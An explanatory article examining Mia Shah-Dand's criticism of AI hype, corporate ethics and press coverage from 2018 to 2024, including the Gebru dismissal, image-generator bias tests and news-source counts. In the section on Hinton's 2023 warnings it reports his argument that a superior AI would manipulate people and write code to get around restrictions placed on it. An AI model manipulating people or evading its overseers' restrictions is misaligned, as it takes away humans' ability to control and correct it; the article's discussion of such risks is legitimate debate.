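# Mia Shah-Dand's critique of AI hype in industry and the media

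## Who Mia Shah-Dand is and what she said about AI claims before ChatGPT (2018 to 2022)

Mia Shah-Dand is the chief executive of Lighthouse3, a research and advisory firm in Oakland, California, that advises large organisations on how to adopt new technology. She also founded Women in AI Ethics, a network that publishes an annual list of women who work on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI). She criticises the way companies and journalists talk about AI, mostly in short posts. In 2018 she was herself passing on warnings about sentient machines, but by 2023 she was arguing that companies exaggerate what AI can do, that the press repeats their claims, and that women and other people with little power over the technology suffer the consequences.

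AI hype means claims about what AI can do, or soon will do, that go beyond the evidence and serve to promote AI. A wrong forecast from someone with nothing to promote is not hype, and neither is a sales pitch that the evidence supports. In practice, forecasts are the hardest claims to judge, because nobody can check them when they are made and some that looked wild have come true.

Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts and spreads the inflated claims it attacks. For example, someone who warns that an advertising algorithm can control people's minds has accepted the advertiser's claim that the algorithm works. A couple of Shah-Dand's earliest posts come close to criti-hype.

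### Career, network and current roles

In Lighthouse3's *12 Amazing Women in AI and Ethics to Follow in 2018* (2018), which she signed as Mia Dand, Shah-Dand introduced herself as a marketing leader who had built programmes for new digital technology at Google, Symantec, HP and eBay. Readers complained that the list left out too many people. On 29 October 2018 she published a longer one, "100 Brilliant Women in AI Ethics", on the Lighthouse3 site. To qualify, a person had to identify as a woman, work primarily on the ethics of AI and actively promote responsible AI. Candidates could nominate themselves or their peers.

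The list was a response to event organisers and hiring managers who kept giving the excuse that they knew no qualified women, according to Women in AI Ethics' *5 Year Impact Report* (2024), which Shah-Dand co-edited. A network grew up around the list, holding its first gatherings in Oxford and Silicon Valley in 2019 and launching an expert directory in 2020. A mentoring programme followed during the pandemic and drew 130 participants from 23 countries. The Ford Foundation and Omidyar Network became the network's first foundation backers in 2022, and by 2023 the directory had 900 entries. The network, which supplied these figures, also acknowledges that lists are prone to self-selection and out of date as soon as they appear.

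Her biographies do not all agree. One from the AI conference DeepFest still lists her on the advisory board of the Artificial Intelligence & Equality Initiative at the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute, but Carnegie Council's *Mia Shah-Dand*, the institute's profile of her, lists her as a former member. Women in AI Ethics' *I am giving up*, a post of April 2024, is an April Fools' joke in which she announced that she was stepping down and handing the network to "a well-rested cis white man". Its postscript wishes everyone a happy April 1. She was still using both titles, chief executive and founder, when she spoke at DeepFest in 2025, according to *AI Ethics* in DeepDive, the conference's newsletter.

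### Sentient machines and corporate talk, 2018

Her February 2018 post about twelve women opened with the possibility of sentient machines that think and act like people. In the next sentence, she turned to human bias in algorithms, which she described as already present, and autonomous "killer" robots, which she saw on the horizon. She gave all three as reasons to discuss AI's dangers openly, without ranking them.

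A second post from that year, "12 Organizations Saving Humanity from the Dark Side of AI", also on the Lighthouse3 site, went further. It opened with physicist Stephen Hawking's warning to the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". Hawking reasoned that such a system would redesign itself faster and faster, and that humans, limited by slow biological evolution, could not keep up. Shah-Dand did not question this. She called a safe transition to the age of AI one of the greatest challenges of the time and recommended organisations working on it. They included the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in AI, and the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's social effects. She also listed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Life Institute, both known for their concern with existential risk from AI, meaning the possibility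 that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future.

The Hawking passage is a doubtful example of criti-hype, because Hawking had no AI to sell and a warning can be frightening without being inflated. Many researchers take this one seriously. A better candidate comes later in the same post, where Shah-Dand recommended OpenAI, the company that would release ChatGPT four years later, as an organisation finding the path to safe artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across the whole range of mental work. She was repeating OpenAI's description of itself without comment. By May 2023, when she wrote about the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, she was attacking the kind of talk she had opened this post with.

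The October list shows the same mixture. It includes Timnit Gebru and Joy Buolamwini, known for their work on discrimination in AI systems, and Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind who studies how advanced AI might act in ways its designers didn't intend. Shah-Dand evidently saw both kinds of work as part of one field in 2018.

Her most substantial piece that year was about companies. Lighthouse3's *6 Reasons AI Ethics in Corporations is All Talk and No Action* (2018) carries no byline, but the author writes in the first person and asks for replies to Shah-Dand's Twitter account. Firms had begun to announce codes of AI ethics, and she wanted to explain why so little came of them. Her reasons are mostly about incentives:

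- Ethics work brings in no revenue, and nobody wins a promotion for averting a crisis decades away.
- Speed decides who wins. The first advice she got from a leader at a large technology company was to "Run as fast as you can."
- Chief executives at large listed companies stay a median of five years, so the trouble they store up lands on a successor.
- Opinion splits between people who think well-meaning engineers can fix everything and people who exaggerate the risks until no solution is good enough.
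- Companies face neither a reward for good conduct nor a penalty for bad, and she doubted that American politicians would agree on regulation.
- Even willing companies lack the skills to identify the risks, and many of their codes point in a direction without telling anyone what to do.

Her remedies were practical and rather mild. She recommended that companies brief their executives, train new employees and bring in ethicists, privacy advocates and the people who use the systems. The most concrete example was an unnamed financial institution where one team builds an algorithm and another tests it.

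The post offers thin evidence. It relies on an interview with the analyst Neil Raden, some business surveys and Shah-Dand's own time in the industry, and she did not follow any one company's code to see what became of it. Her reasoning still explains why announcing a code is much easier than carrying it out. The same reasoning could easily apply to announcements about what a product can do, but she did not apply it to them in 2018. The only hype she complained of was the "over-hyping of risks", in the fourth reason, and even there she wanted companies to weigh benefits and risks together. In the opening lines she blamed Hollywood for the fear of sentient machines, but said AI ethics deserved the attention that this fear had brought it.

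### Myth-busting and the dismissal of Timnit Gebru, 2020

In 2020 Shah-Dand was hosting monthly discussions on Twitter, and for 27 March she invited Dagmar Monett, a professor of computer science at the Berlin School of Economics and Law. Lighthouse3's *AI Ethics Twitter Chat* (2020) billed the session as "AI Myth-Busting" and said Monett would help separate fact from fiction and hype, starting with what AI is and is not. The summary listed numbered items under the question "Fact or Fiction?", and the first was about the nature of AI. That was a sensible place to begin, because a company that can call any software "AI" can benefit from the reputation of the best systems even when its own is among the worst.

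Other guests that year took her further from Hawking's position. In May she hosted Meredith Broussard, whose book *Artificial Unintelligence* is about the limits of computers. In June Safiya Noble discussed racism in search engines. In September she hosted Virginia Eubanks, whose *Automating Inequality* is about software that profiles and polices the poor, and told her that the book resonated with her as someone who grew up poor. The machines in these books are nowhere near sentient but are still dangerous, sometimes because they work badly. Lighthouse3 meanwhile adopted the slogan "We separate the hype from reality." The firm sells advice on technology, so it benefits commercially when clients believe there is hype to separate, though that doesn't make the advice wrong.

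Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, had been on the first list in 2018 and had given a fireside chat with Shah-Dand for the network's 2020 summit. On 2 December that year, Google forced Gebru out after a long disagreement over a research paper on the risks of large language models. These systems, which are trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language, were central to Google's business.

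Gebru gave her account to MIT Technology Review twelve days later. In the week before Thanksgiving, a vice-president told her to retract the paper. Gebru spent the holiday writing a six-page response to the criticism she could gather, and asked for a conversation. The vice-president replied by asking her to confirm that she had either withdrawn the paper or removed the authors' names. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's research division, said in an email that the paper had gaps and missed some of the literature. Gebru replied that it cited 128 works and that her team had sought comments from people who built such models and from people likely to disagree. Google maintained that she had resigned, and it declined to comment on the interview. By 15 December, more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition calling her removal research censorship.

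The firing was partly personal for Shah-Dand's network. In "We Stand With Timnit", a post on the Women in AI Ethics blog, she wrote that when planning for the summit began, she had never imagined the firing would be a topic. It also looked like a hard test of her 2018 argument. Google had hired prominent critics and given them a team, but managers overruled them when their research touched a core product. Gebru's co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, who was also on the first list, described the danger of such jobs as "fig leaf" work, which covers a problem without changing it.

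The case supports Shah-Dand's view of corporate ethics better than it supports a claim about hype. Gebru did not think the outcome was about the paper alone, and described two years of conflict over diversity and how managers treated her. The case does not establish that Google wanted the paper withdrawn to protect inflated claims. But it drew the attention of people in AI ethics to language models two years before most of the public had used one, and made it much harder to avoid the question of who gets to assess a company's technology.

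### Testing an image generator, August 2022

The next wave of excitement was about AI-generated images. In July 2022 OpenAI opened a test version of DALL·E, which produces images from written descriptions, to a wider public. It was an early success of generative AI, or systems that produce text, images, sound or video on request. On 18 August Shah-Dand published "I am the future of AI" on the network's blog, and Women in AI Ethics later reprinted part of it. She noted the enthusiasm on social media, mentioned the unsettled questions about artists and ownership, and described trying a generator herself with words such as "computer scientist", "data scientist" and "expert", all of which gave her fuzzy images of white men.

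The generator Shah-Dand tried was DALL·E mini, a much smaller imitation of OpenAI's model that independent developers had built and soon renamed Craiyon. She identified it correctly, but she moved from OpenAI's announcement to her own result within a few lines, so a hurried reader could easily think she had tested OpenAI's model.

A trial like this shows that the model could produce the stereotype and that a user did not have to search hard for it, but it cannot show how often it did so. DALL·E mini returned nine pictures for each request. If it drew people in proportion to a profession in which one in five is a woman, all nine would be men about 13% of the time by chance (0.8 to the ninth power), so one such grid means little. Three grids with no women in any of them would turn up about 0.2% of the time. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for what she saw, if her description is exact.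 But she chose the words herself, including only ones where she had reason to expect men.

Systematic testing of DALL·E mini supported what she said. For dozens of occupations, the model tended to draw only men or only women; its pilots, builders and plumbers were all men. The developers had warned that it might reinforce social biases, and Shah-Dand quoted a warning to that effect from the site.

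The larger models of the time had the same fault. For *Reproducing inequality*, staff at the United Nations Development Programme asked OpenAI's DALL·E 2 and a rival, Stable Diffusion, to picture an "engineer", a "scientist", a "mathematician" and an "IT expert". Men appeared in 75 to 100% of the images. This too was a small experiment, but it covered the OpenAI system that Shah-Dand's trial had missed. Women hold about a third of jobs in science and technology by the network's own figure, so a generator that showed 75% men would somewhat exaggerate an existing imbalance, while one that showed only men would be far from any real workforce.

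Those percentages come from 2022 models and can't be assumed to hold for the generators of 2026. Companies can change what a generator draws by default, and change it back, by retraining it or quietly rewriting users' requests. In ANU's *The death of inclusive AI*, Thao Phan, a sociologist who studies race and gender in algorithmic culture, says that protections meant to produce diverse images seem to have vanished since the last US presidential election, leaving "homogenous images of bland white men". Phan gives no count to support this impression.

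Shah-Dand's conclusion in August 2022 was mainly about changing who the public thinks of as an expert, not about repairing the model. Her post launched a campaign of career stories about women and non-binary people who work in AI, with more than 40 stories by June 2023. She criticized the excitement about DALL·E for ignoring the people missing from its pictures, but she did not accuse OpenAI of overstating what the model could do.

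## Her 2023 case against company marketing and press coverage

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by the following spring warnings about AI were front-page news. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which Shah-Dand had recommended to her readers in 2018, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. On 1 May the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies today's chatbots, announced that he had left Google so that he could talk about the dangers of AI.

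Shah-Dand responded on 5 May with Women in AI Ethics' *Changing the things we cannot accept*, a short, angry post in the first person. She argued that warnings like Stephen Hawking's, which she had repeated without question five years earlier, were a form of advertising. Fear sells, she wrote, so AI makers who talk about extinction get free press while they keep investing in the technology they claim to dread. She also argued that words such as "sentience" and "singularity" shift responsibility from the makers to the machines. She criticised the media for giving a platform to the rich and powerful while women who had warned earlier went unheard. She proposed hiring women and funding work led by minorities.

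Her claims about motives are the weakest part of her case. Her arguments about responsibility and the press could hold even if every executive who warned of extinction was sincere.

### What she took from Noble and Farrell

She begins with a remark by Safiya Noble, one of her Twitter guests in 2020. Noble said she knew people who warned about Google and AI, "but we didn't collect $44M along the way" and then shrug. Google paid that sum for Hinton's company in 2013, according to Fortune (2023).

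Noble's remark works as a charge of hypocrisy only if Hinton already had his fears when he took the money, and by his own account he did not. Thalen, in *Google's ex-AI chief praised for speaking out*, quotes him as saying he had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, or further. He had changed his mind within the past year. The remark works better as a complaint about rewards, since some of the people who saw trouble early lost their jobs, while Hinton, who saw it late, had already sold his company and now had the world's attention.

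Shah-Dand also borrows from "The Prodigal Techbro" (The Conversationalist, 2020), an essay by Maria Farrell, a writer with long experience of digital rights work. The essay is about people such as Roger McNamee, an early investor in Facebook, and Tristan Harris, once a design ethicist at Google, rather than about AI. In her account, they discover that the companies that made their careers are toxic, then go straight to book deals and think-tank money. They skip the part of the parable where the prodigal son hits rock bottom and has to apologise. Activists who never took tech money get no such welcome, so Farrell asks why anyone would do the right thing from the beginning.

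Shah-Dand quotes Farrell accurately on the harm of letting such people control the story, but her paraphrase claims much more than the essay does. She credits Farrell with pointing out a strategic plan to distract the media and influence a credulous public. Farrell accuses her prodigals of laundering their reputations, but she also calls them "generally thoughtful and well-meaning" and describes no plan. Hinton also fits the type poorly, because he never turned on his old employer. WHDH, a Boston television station, carried his tweet saying that Google had "acted very responsibly".

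### Warnings as advertising

An AI company's interest in frightening people cannot show that the risks are "imagined", as Shah-Dand calls them. A company that sells burglar alarms profits from talk of burglary, and burglaries still happen. Motive does matter when nobody can check a claim, as with most forecasts, because the listener has little to go on except the speaker. The sensible response is to discount the executive's word and look at people with less to sell and the reasons they give.

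Some of those people agreed with Hinton. Yoshua Bengio said he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton's concerns in an Associated Press story that Fortune (2023) carried on 3 May. Bengio had shared computer science's Turing Award with Hinton and had never taken a job at a technology giant.

Hinton also gave reasons. In one, quoted in People of Color in Tech's *AI 'Godfather' Warns Of Better Form Of Intelligence As He Quits Google* (2023), he said that the brain has about 100 trillion connections and the largest language models had at most a trillion, yet GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, knew hundreds of times more than any one person. He said that perhaps it had a better way of learning. He gave another reason in a television interview with CNN (2023) on 2 May. He said that a system much smarter than people would be good at manipulating them, having learned how from them, and that because it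 can write programs, it would find ways around the restrictions they set. He could think of few cases in which a less intelligent thing controls a more intelligent one. Shah-Dand did not challenge any of these steps, though each is open to dispute.

Her evidence that the alarm about AI is a marketing ploy is the "unlimited free press" it attracts. Heavy coverage shows that editors wanted the story, but not that anyone planned it or that it sold anything. Her comparison with guns, which she says also sell on fear, is weaker than it looks, because a gun promises protection from the burglar, whereas in an AI warning the product is the danger. The warning works as an advertisement only if customers reason that anything strong enough to be dangerous must be strong enough to be useful. An investor might think that way, but a hospital looking for software to write its letters probably wouldn't.

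The Associated Press story includes an example that complicates her argument. Aidan Gomez, one of the inventors of the design behind modern language models, by then ran the AI company Cohere. He had the same commercial reasons as anyone to make his product sound powerful, yet he called the talk of extinction "detached from the reality" of what the systems could do and harmful to practical policy. Hinton, an investor in Cohere, was raising the alarm that Gomez rejected. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, also rejected the idea that smarter machines would dominate people. Two men's views don't settle what the industry as a whole was doing, but they show that reassurance can suit a company too. A theory that counts both alarm and reassurance as marketing doesn't explain much about why companies choose one or the other.

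New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* made a more careful version of the argument that same spring. It notes that Elon Musk and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, were among the most vocal in predicting an AI apocalypse, and that alarm kept their names in the press. It also concedes that they might actually believe their predictions. This concession strengthens the argument, because alarm can serve a company's interests even when it is sincere. Shah-Dand wrote of "feigned concerns", a claim that is much harder to support because it requires showing what people privately thought.

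Her point about the money is stronger. The companies did carry on, and Hinton held a stake in at least one of them. But investing in a technology does not prove that someone is only pretending to fear it. People can keep building it with a fairly clear conscience if they believe that others won't stop. Hinton told CNN that he had not signed the pause letter because if people in America stopped, people in China wouldn't.

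This belief is also very convenient, as Hinton partly admitted. He told the New York Times that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that if he hadn't done the work, somebody else would have. Shah-Dand takes this as an admission that money tempted him, though the remark doesn't mention money. Her broader objection is sound, because everyone in the industry can use that excuse at once, so it never gives anyone a reason to stop.

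### Hinton's side, and what he said about Gebru

Shah-Dand is less fair to Hinton. She places him among tech celebrities who sell "panic-as-a-business", and a few lines later describes billionaires who lament the risks of their own products. Hinton had just quit his job at Google, the company whose products were in question. The Christian Science Monitor reported his remark about speaking freely on safety: "As long as I'm paid by Google, I can't do that." Shah-Dand quotes another remark from the same period, that his praise for Google would be more credible once he had left, and reads it as a promise to keep advocating for the company. He did keep praising it, but leaving also freed him to say things that could hurt its business. He also told the BBC, at 75, that it was time to retire anyway.

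The best support for her irritation is an exchange from the CNN interview that she did not quote. Jake Tapper asked Hinton whether he wished he had stood behind earlier whistleblowers such as Timnit Gebru. Tapper referred to Gebru as a man, and Hinton corrected him. Hinton then said that the whistleblowers' concerns were "rather different" from his own and not as "existentially serious" as the idea of machines taking over. He added that it is easier to speak up after leaving.

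Margaret Mitchell, Gebru's former co-lead, told the Associated Press that it was a privilege to skip past discrimination, hate speech and non-consensual pornography "to worry about something farther off." Meredith Whittaker, another former Google employee and by then president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, replied to the CNN remark in the Fast Company article *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'*. She took it to mean that the harms were not existential to him.

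Hinton was comparing how bad the outcomes would be, and in severity, losing control of the future is worse than a discriminatory hiring tool, while Mitchell was comparing harms people already suffer with one that might never come. Both comparisons can be right. But Tapper had asked whether Hinton should have backed his colleagues, and Hinton's ranking of dangers doesn't answer that. Someone can consider Gebru's concerns less serious than their own and still object when managers suppress her research. Whittaker said she hadn't seen Hinton support Gebru and Mitchell, or her own campaign against Google's work on military drones.

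### Sentience and responsibility

Shah-Dand argues that words such as "sentience" and "singularity" shift responsibility and legal liability from wealthy creators to their machines. Sentience is the capacity to feel, and the singularity is a supposed moment after which machines improve themselves too fast for people to keep up. Whittaker had said something similar in 2022, after the Google engineer Blake Lemoine claimed that one of the company's chatbots was sentient. She told Vice that the discussion felt like a "well-calibrated distraction" that took the pressure off big technology companies.

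If a newspaper reports that a chatbot "decided" to insult a customer, readers will look for the fault in the chatbot rather than in the company that released it without testing it properly. Lemoine seems to have believed what he said, but his claim could still mislead people about who is responsible.

The legal half of her claim is less well supported. She names no company that escaped liability because people thought its machine had a mind. A public warning could just as easily count against the maker, who could hardly claim that nobody foresaw the danger.

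Warnings about losing control don't depend on sentience either. Hinton's argument was about manipulation and programming, and a system could do both without feeling anything. So when Whittaker answered that there was no evidence of a "spark of consciousness" in large models, she was disputing a claim his argument didn't need. Hinton also told Tapper that the companies were the most likely to see how to keep AI under control. That leaves them with both the responsibility and the power, and Shah-Dand would presumably object to their having the power.

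Journalists do write about chatbots as if they were people, though not always to the companies' benefit. *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* describes such language both in stories that repeat a company's account uncritically and in hostile ones that call chatbots "bullshitters". In *Framing Generative AI* (2026), Hyunmin Lee and Hana Park found that the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal placed responsibility for ethical problems at the level of society more often than with individuals. Because "society" is a broad category, this finding doesn't show how often the newspapers blamed the companies themselves.

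### Whom journalists listen to

Shah-Dand writes that the industry routinely ignores warnings from women. Gebru's warnings, however, were not ignored. Her managers took her paper seriously enough to fight over it, and her dismissal drew wide coverage. Within days of Hinton's announcement, reporters also went back to women who had warned earlier, including Mitchell in the Associated Press story and Whittaker in Fast Company. On the day Shah-Dand published her post, People of Color in Tech ran an article stating in its headline that Black women "said it first".

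Hinton's warning overlapped only partly with theirs, so an editor who ran it was not simply giving a man credit for a woman's idea. His fears about fake text and images were similar to theirs, but his fear of a takeover was not. Gebru, Mitchell and two co-authors had recently dismissed concern about "imaginary 'powerful digital minds'" and asked people to look at the companies' exploitative practices instead.

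The rest of her complaint concerns authority. Journalists treated Hinton's change of mind as an event and often brought in the women to comment on it. Whittaker described the attitude as "finally we're hearing it from the father, so it must be true". The White House invited the chief executives of Google, Microsoft and OpenAI to discuss AI's risks with Vice President Kamala Harris that same week.

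Counts of sources mostly support her here. An early one, the Reuters Institute's 2018 *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, covered eight months of reporting in six British news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about industry products, announcements and initiatives. Nielsen writes in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* that a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice the share from universities.

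The New York Times looked even more dependent on industry in early 2024. Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, examined a sample of the newspaper's AI articles from January to March and found that 67% of the people quoted worked in commercial technology. Of all the people mentioned, 61% worked in commercial technology and 3.5% came from civil society organisations. The newspaper tended to call industry insiders "AI experts", but called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert". Barakat does not give the sample's size, and the sample included stories about companies' own business, where quotes from company sources are to be expected.

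The most detailed recent count of human sources in AI news coverage comes from Spain. In *¿Quién puede hablar sobre inteligencia artificial?*, Eizmendi-Iraola and Peña-Fernández (2026) identified 529 human sources in 311 articles with AI in the headline, published on the websites of El País and El Mundo between January and June 2025. About 49% were technology executives, consultants and others in the private sector, 31% came from universities and research, and 13% came from government. Women made up 27% of the sources (142).

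AI coverage as a whole was not measurably worse than Spanish news of all kinds, in which roughly 29% of the people are women. With 529 sources, the margin of error is about four percentage points either way. The gap was wider in stories strictly about technology, where women were 19% of the sources, compared with 37% in stories about health and 40% in those about education. Shah-Dand's network puts women at about a third of the science and technology workforce, which suggests that reporters were making the imbalance worse, though the senior people they like to quote are probably more often men.

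Women made up just under 30% of the sources in articles about AI's threats and risks, slightly above their average share. This counts against her argument, because one would expect a below-average share if the press were using stories of danger mainly to promote famous men.

It is easier to count who speaks in news coverage than how often a company's claim goes unchallenged. Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute, reviewed the research and concluded that coverage tends to follow industry sources and often takes their claims at face value. However, most of the studies he relied on predate the generative AI boom.

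Newer studies have found a more sceptical press. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of the New York Times, the Dutch De Volkskrant and the Brazilian Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023, which includes the weeks Shah-Dand was writing about. The study found fascination with ChatGPT but also more criticism than earlier accounts had assumed. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, found that three leading American dailies were mostly cautious and gave more space to everyday uses and current effects than to speculation about the future. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) also found that North American coverage leans towards caution, and attributed much of this to the general negativity of the region's news.

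Vicsek and colleagues found that the American newspapers concentrated on AI's present effects, which is roughly what Shah-Dand wanted from them. She could reply that gloomy coverage is what she was complaining about, which would be fair if the gloom were about extinction. But if she counted every kind of negative story as free advertising, no coverage could ever be evidence against her argument.

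The same study also contains the best evidence for her suspicion of company sources. Articles were more positive when the only people discussing an AI tool were its developers or sellers. The comparison cannot prove that the absence of critics caused the more positive tone, because reporters may seek out fewer sources for a routine product story. But it fits her argument without requiring assumptions about what anyone secretly believed.

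### Hiring and funding as the remedy

Shah-Dand wrote that hiring women and adequately funding minority-led work in technology ethics would address many of the field's problems. She had mostly paid for Women in AI Ethics herself since 2018, and many of its successes relied on women's unpaid work. She complained that funders kept giving to organisations that already had plenty of money, most of them led by white men.

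She stood to gain from this advice, since her own network was looking for funds. The proposal still deserves to be judged on its merits, because self-interest is a poor reason to dismiss it, just as it was when she applied that standard to Hinton.

Some evidence supports hiring more women in newsrooms. Men's bylines outnumbered women's almost four to one in the Spanish sample, and Eizmendi-Iraola and Peña-Fernández report that female journalists tended to include a larger share of female sources. A directory of experts like the one Shah-Dand's network runs could also help, if reporters lack names and aren't just calling the same people out of habit.

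The case is much weaker inside AI companies, since Google pushed out Gebru and then Mitchell after hiring them. Funding critics who don't work for the companies avoids that problem. Gebru took this route when she founded the Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute. Outside researchers gain independence but often lose access to the systems they want to examine, and Shah-Dand did not say how they would regain it.

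## How she connects hype to harm and exclusion (2023 and 2024)

In the year after her post about Hinton, Shah-Dand and her network shifted their focus from how companies benefit from hype to how it harms other people. They argued that hype misleads people who can't get reliable information, obscures the work of women who gave earlier warnings, and draws attention away from people whom AI already harms. Shah-Dand signed only a few of these texts. Women in AI Ethics credits most of its blog posts to "WAIE writer", though several are in the first person and describe her own classes and talks. Many of the posts are event invitations that include two or three sentences of argument.

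### Free hype and paywalled knowledge

On 13 July 2023 Women in AI Ethics announced "AI for Communities", a series of free classes in public libraries. The unsigned announcement opened with the reason for the classes, that false information spreads easily because hype is free and credible information is behind paywalls. The network repeated this in August in *'AI for Communities' is coming to a public library near you!*, when it brought the classes from Brooklyn to San Mateo County, California.

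Paywalls are probably the smallest part of the problem. Plenty of good material was free in 2023, including most new AI research papers and the online course Elements of AI, whose creator, Teemu Roos, sat on the network's advisory board. Shah-Dand soon named more important obstacles. In *Can you teach AI without (access to) digital technology?*, a first-person post for Women in AI Ethics dated 21 September 2023, she wrote that more than 44 million American households had no high-speed internet, that a third of the world's population was offline, and that only two-thirds of women used the internet. By her own figures, two-thirds of all people used it too, so the figures are stronger evidence about poverty and access than about gender.

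Her other obstacle was language. In "AI for everyone or AI for the chosen few?", written that autumn, she told readers of Women in AI Ethics that most teaching material on AI is full of jargon, designed for children, or too simplified to be useful. She blamed the idea that technology should be left to technologists because it is all maths and science.

None of these posts offers evidence that people with the least access are the most easily misled. The opposite could be true, since someone without an internet connection sees far less promotion of AI than an executive who reads about it every morning. Shah-Dand makes a better argument in her September post, that algorithms influence who gets a job, a loan or medical care whether or not those people are online. But if so, the employers, banks and hospitals that buy the software have the greatest need to see through the hype. An applicant who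 understands a hiring tool perfectly can still lose the job because of it, although she will be better placed to complain.

Brooklyn Public Library's *AI for Communities* (2023) lists three one-hour sessions on Zoom, on 20 July, 27 July and 3 August. The first began with whether machines can think, went through the history of computing, and explained how models depend on data and algorithms. It then turned to AI in everyday life and to bias, and participants got a glossary and a reading list. The second session was about generative AI and the third about safety. In its description of the third, *AI for Communities* states that the hype around AI hides many of its risks.

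People who have no internet can't easily take an online class, though libraries do lend them a connection. In September Shah-Dand tried teaching without any technology. Brooklyn Public Library's *University Open Air* describes an outdoor class in Prospect Park, built on discussion and spoken exercises, about the history of AI and how it can both extend human abilities and amplify human biases. A hackathon followed on 21 October, open to all ages, where people with no technical training would look for hidden biases and mistakes in generative AI. This may be the best idea in the series, because people who catch a chatbot inventing a fact see for themselves that it happens. In March 2024 the network added an evening with authors and scholars, which Brooklyn Public Library's *Beyond the AI Hype* advertised as a chance to debunk popular myths.

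Women in AI Ethics later reported that participants had gained an "un-hyped" understanding of what AI is and is not, along with guidance on privacy, on encountering AI at work or school, and on how little regulation there was. One participant planned to share the material with people confused by "panic news". The evidence is a few grateful comments chosen by the organisers, who published no attendance figures and no test of what anyone learned. A useful test would give people a mixture of true and inflated claims before and after the class. People who had come to doubt everything would rightly do badly on it, because some startling claims about AI are true and AI literacy means being able to judge them.

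### Credit for earlier work

On 4 April 2024 the network published "The AI Ethics Revolution: A Brief Timeline", a record of women's contributions to the field. Its first line dismisses the myth that "genius men in Silicon Valley" are solely responsible for progress in AI. A public toolkit for responsible AI reproduces a passage from Women in AI Ethics' *The AI Ethics Revolution*. In it, the network says that a media frenzy, which it blames on "the peddlers of AI hype", often overshadows women's contributions and sacrifices. The timeline is the network's text, written as "we".

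Shah-Dand made the same complaint under her own name a month later. In the founder's letter that opens the impact report, she wrote that the industry and the media talk so much about the shortage of women studying science that they overlook the women already working in AI. She called this "erasure" and said that preventing it was the reason for documenting these women's milestones. In the closing letter, signed "Mia", she said that hype from heavily funded and mostly male-led organisations was overshadowing ethical voices.

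A dated public record is a good remedy for misplaced credit, since anyone can check who said what first. It is harder to say whether hype caused the misplacement. Shah-Dand's closing letter also says that growing numbers of women and other marginalized experts were getting overdue recognition and invitations from journalists and lawmakers. The boom may have brought women in AI ethics more attention than they'd ever had while reducing their share of the total. Testing this would require comparing their share of coverage before and after ChatGPT, which isn't possible with a count from a single period, such as the Spanish one.

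The boom also brought the field new members. "Ethics in the age of AI", which the network published on 15 January 2024, begins by noting a surge in people who had added "AI Ethicist" to their job titles. This is slightly at odds with the network's wish to open the field. Six months earlier it had listed eight jobs in responsible AI that need no degree in engineering or computer science, and Shah-Dand wanted more people from law and human resources to move into AI. A field that drops formal credentials needs another way to tell experts from opportunists. At least for its first list, the network asked whether a person mainly worked on AI ethics, which is a fairer test than a degree but takes longer to apply.

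Shah-Dand satirizes the subject in "I am giving up.", an April Fools' piece in which she pretends to hand her job to a man. She describes the ideal candidate to readers of Women in AI Ethics. He is good at finding "a comfortable middle ground on all ethical issues", has a profile in the New York Times or a similar publication, and has hired diverse leaders "in secondary positions". Experience of the problems he will work on is nice to have but not required. The selection will take place behind closed doors, and an AI agent will handle any concerns.

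Shah-Dand uses satire to make serious complaints, including about years of unpaid work and cancelled family holidays. She targets both companies and non-profits close to the technology industry. But her satire doesn't describe the whole field accurately. Joy Buolamwini founded the Algorithmic Justice League, Timnit Gebru founded her own research institute, and Meredith Whittaker and Kate Crawford founded the AI Now Institute, and all four received plenty of press coverage. Her caricature describes who has the most money more accurately than who leads AI ethics. This difference matters to her argument because it suggests that women could become prominent in the field without becoming well funded.

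### People already affected

"The key issue at the heart of responsible AI: which humans matter?" appeared on 12 September 2023, after Shah-Dand spoke on a panel about responsible AI at the Toronto International Film Festival. The question in the title is worth asking of any claim about what AI will do for, or to, "humanity". A technology can make people better off on average while harming a particular group, and a warning about everyone's future can leave out people who are in trouble now.

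The network most clearly tried to draw attention to such people with an event about deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or sound made with AI. On 26 March 2024 it invited Yvette Clarke, a Democratic member of Congress from Brooklyn, to a public conversation at the Brooklyn library. The announcement, carried in Brooklyn Paper's *Disinformation, Deepfakes, and other AI-Generated Threats to Women and Democracy* (2024), warned that convincing fakes would deceive voters in a year when countries with nearly half the world's people were holding elections. It also warned of sexual abuse, citing the recent fake images of Taylor Swift.

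The announcement cited a 2019 report in which non-consensual pornography made up 96% of all deepfakes. That figure is a poor guide to all deepfakes in 2024 because it came from a count of online videos, before image generators were widely available. The general pattern is not in much doubt, though. The Office of Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez also says that more than 90% of deepfake videos are non-consensual sexual content, and that women are the targets nine times out of ten.

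The election warning looks weaker in hindsight. Researchers at Britain's Alan Turing Institute found no evidence that AI-generated disinformation changed the result of the American presidential election that November, though they said there was too little data on voters' behaviour to rule it out.

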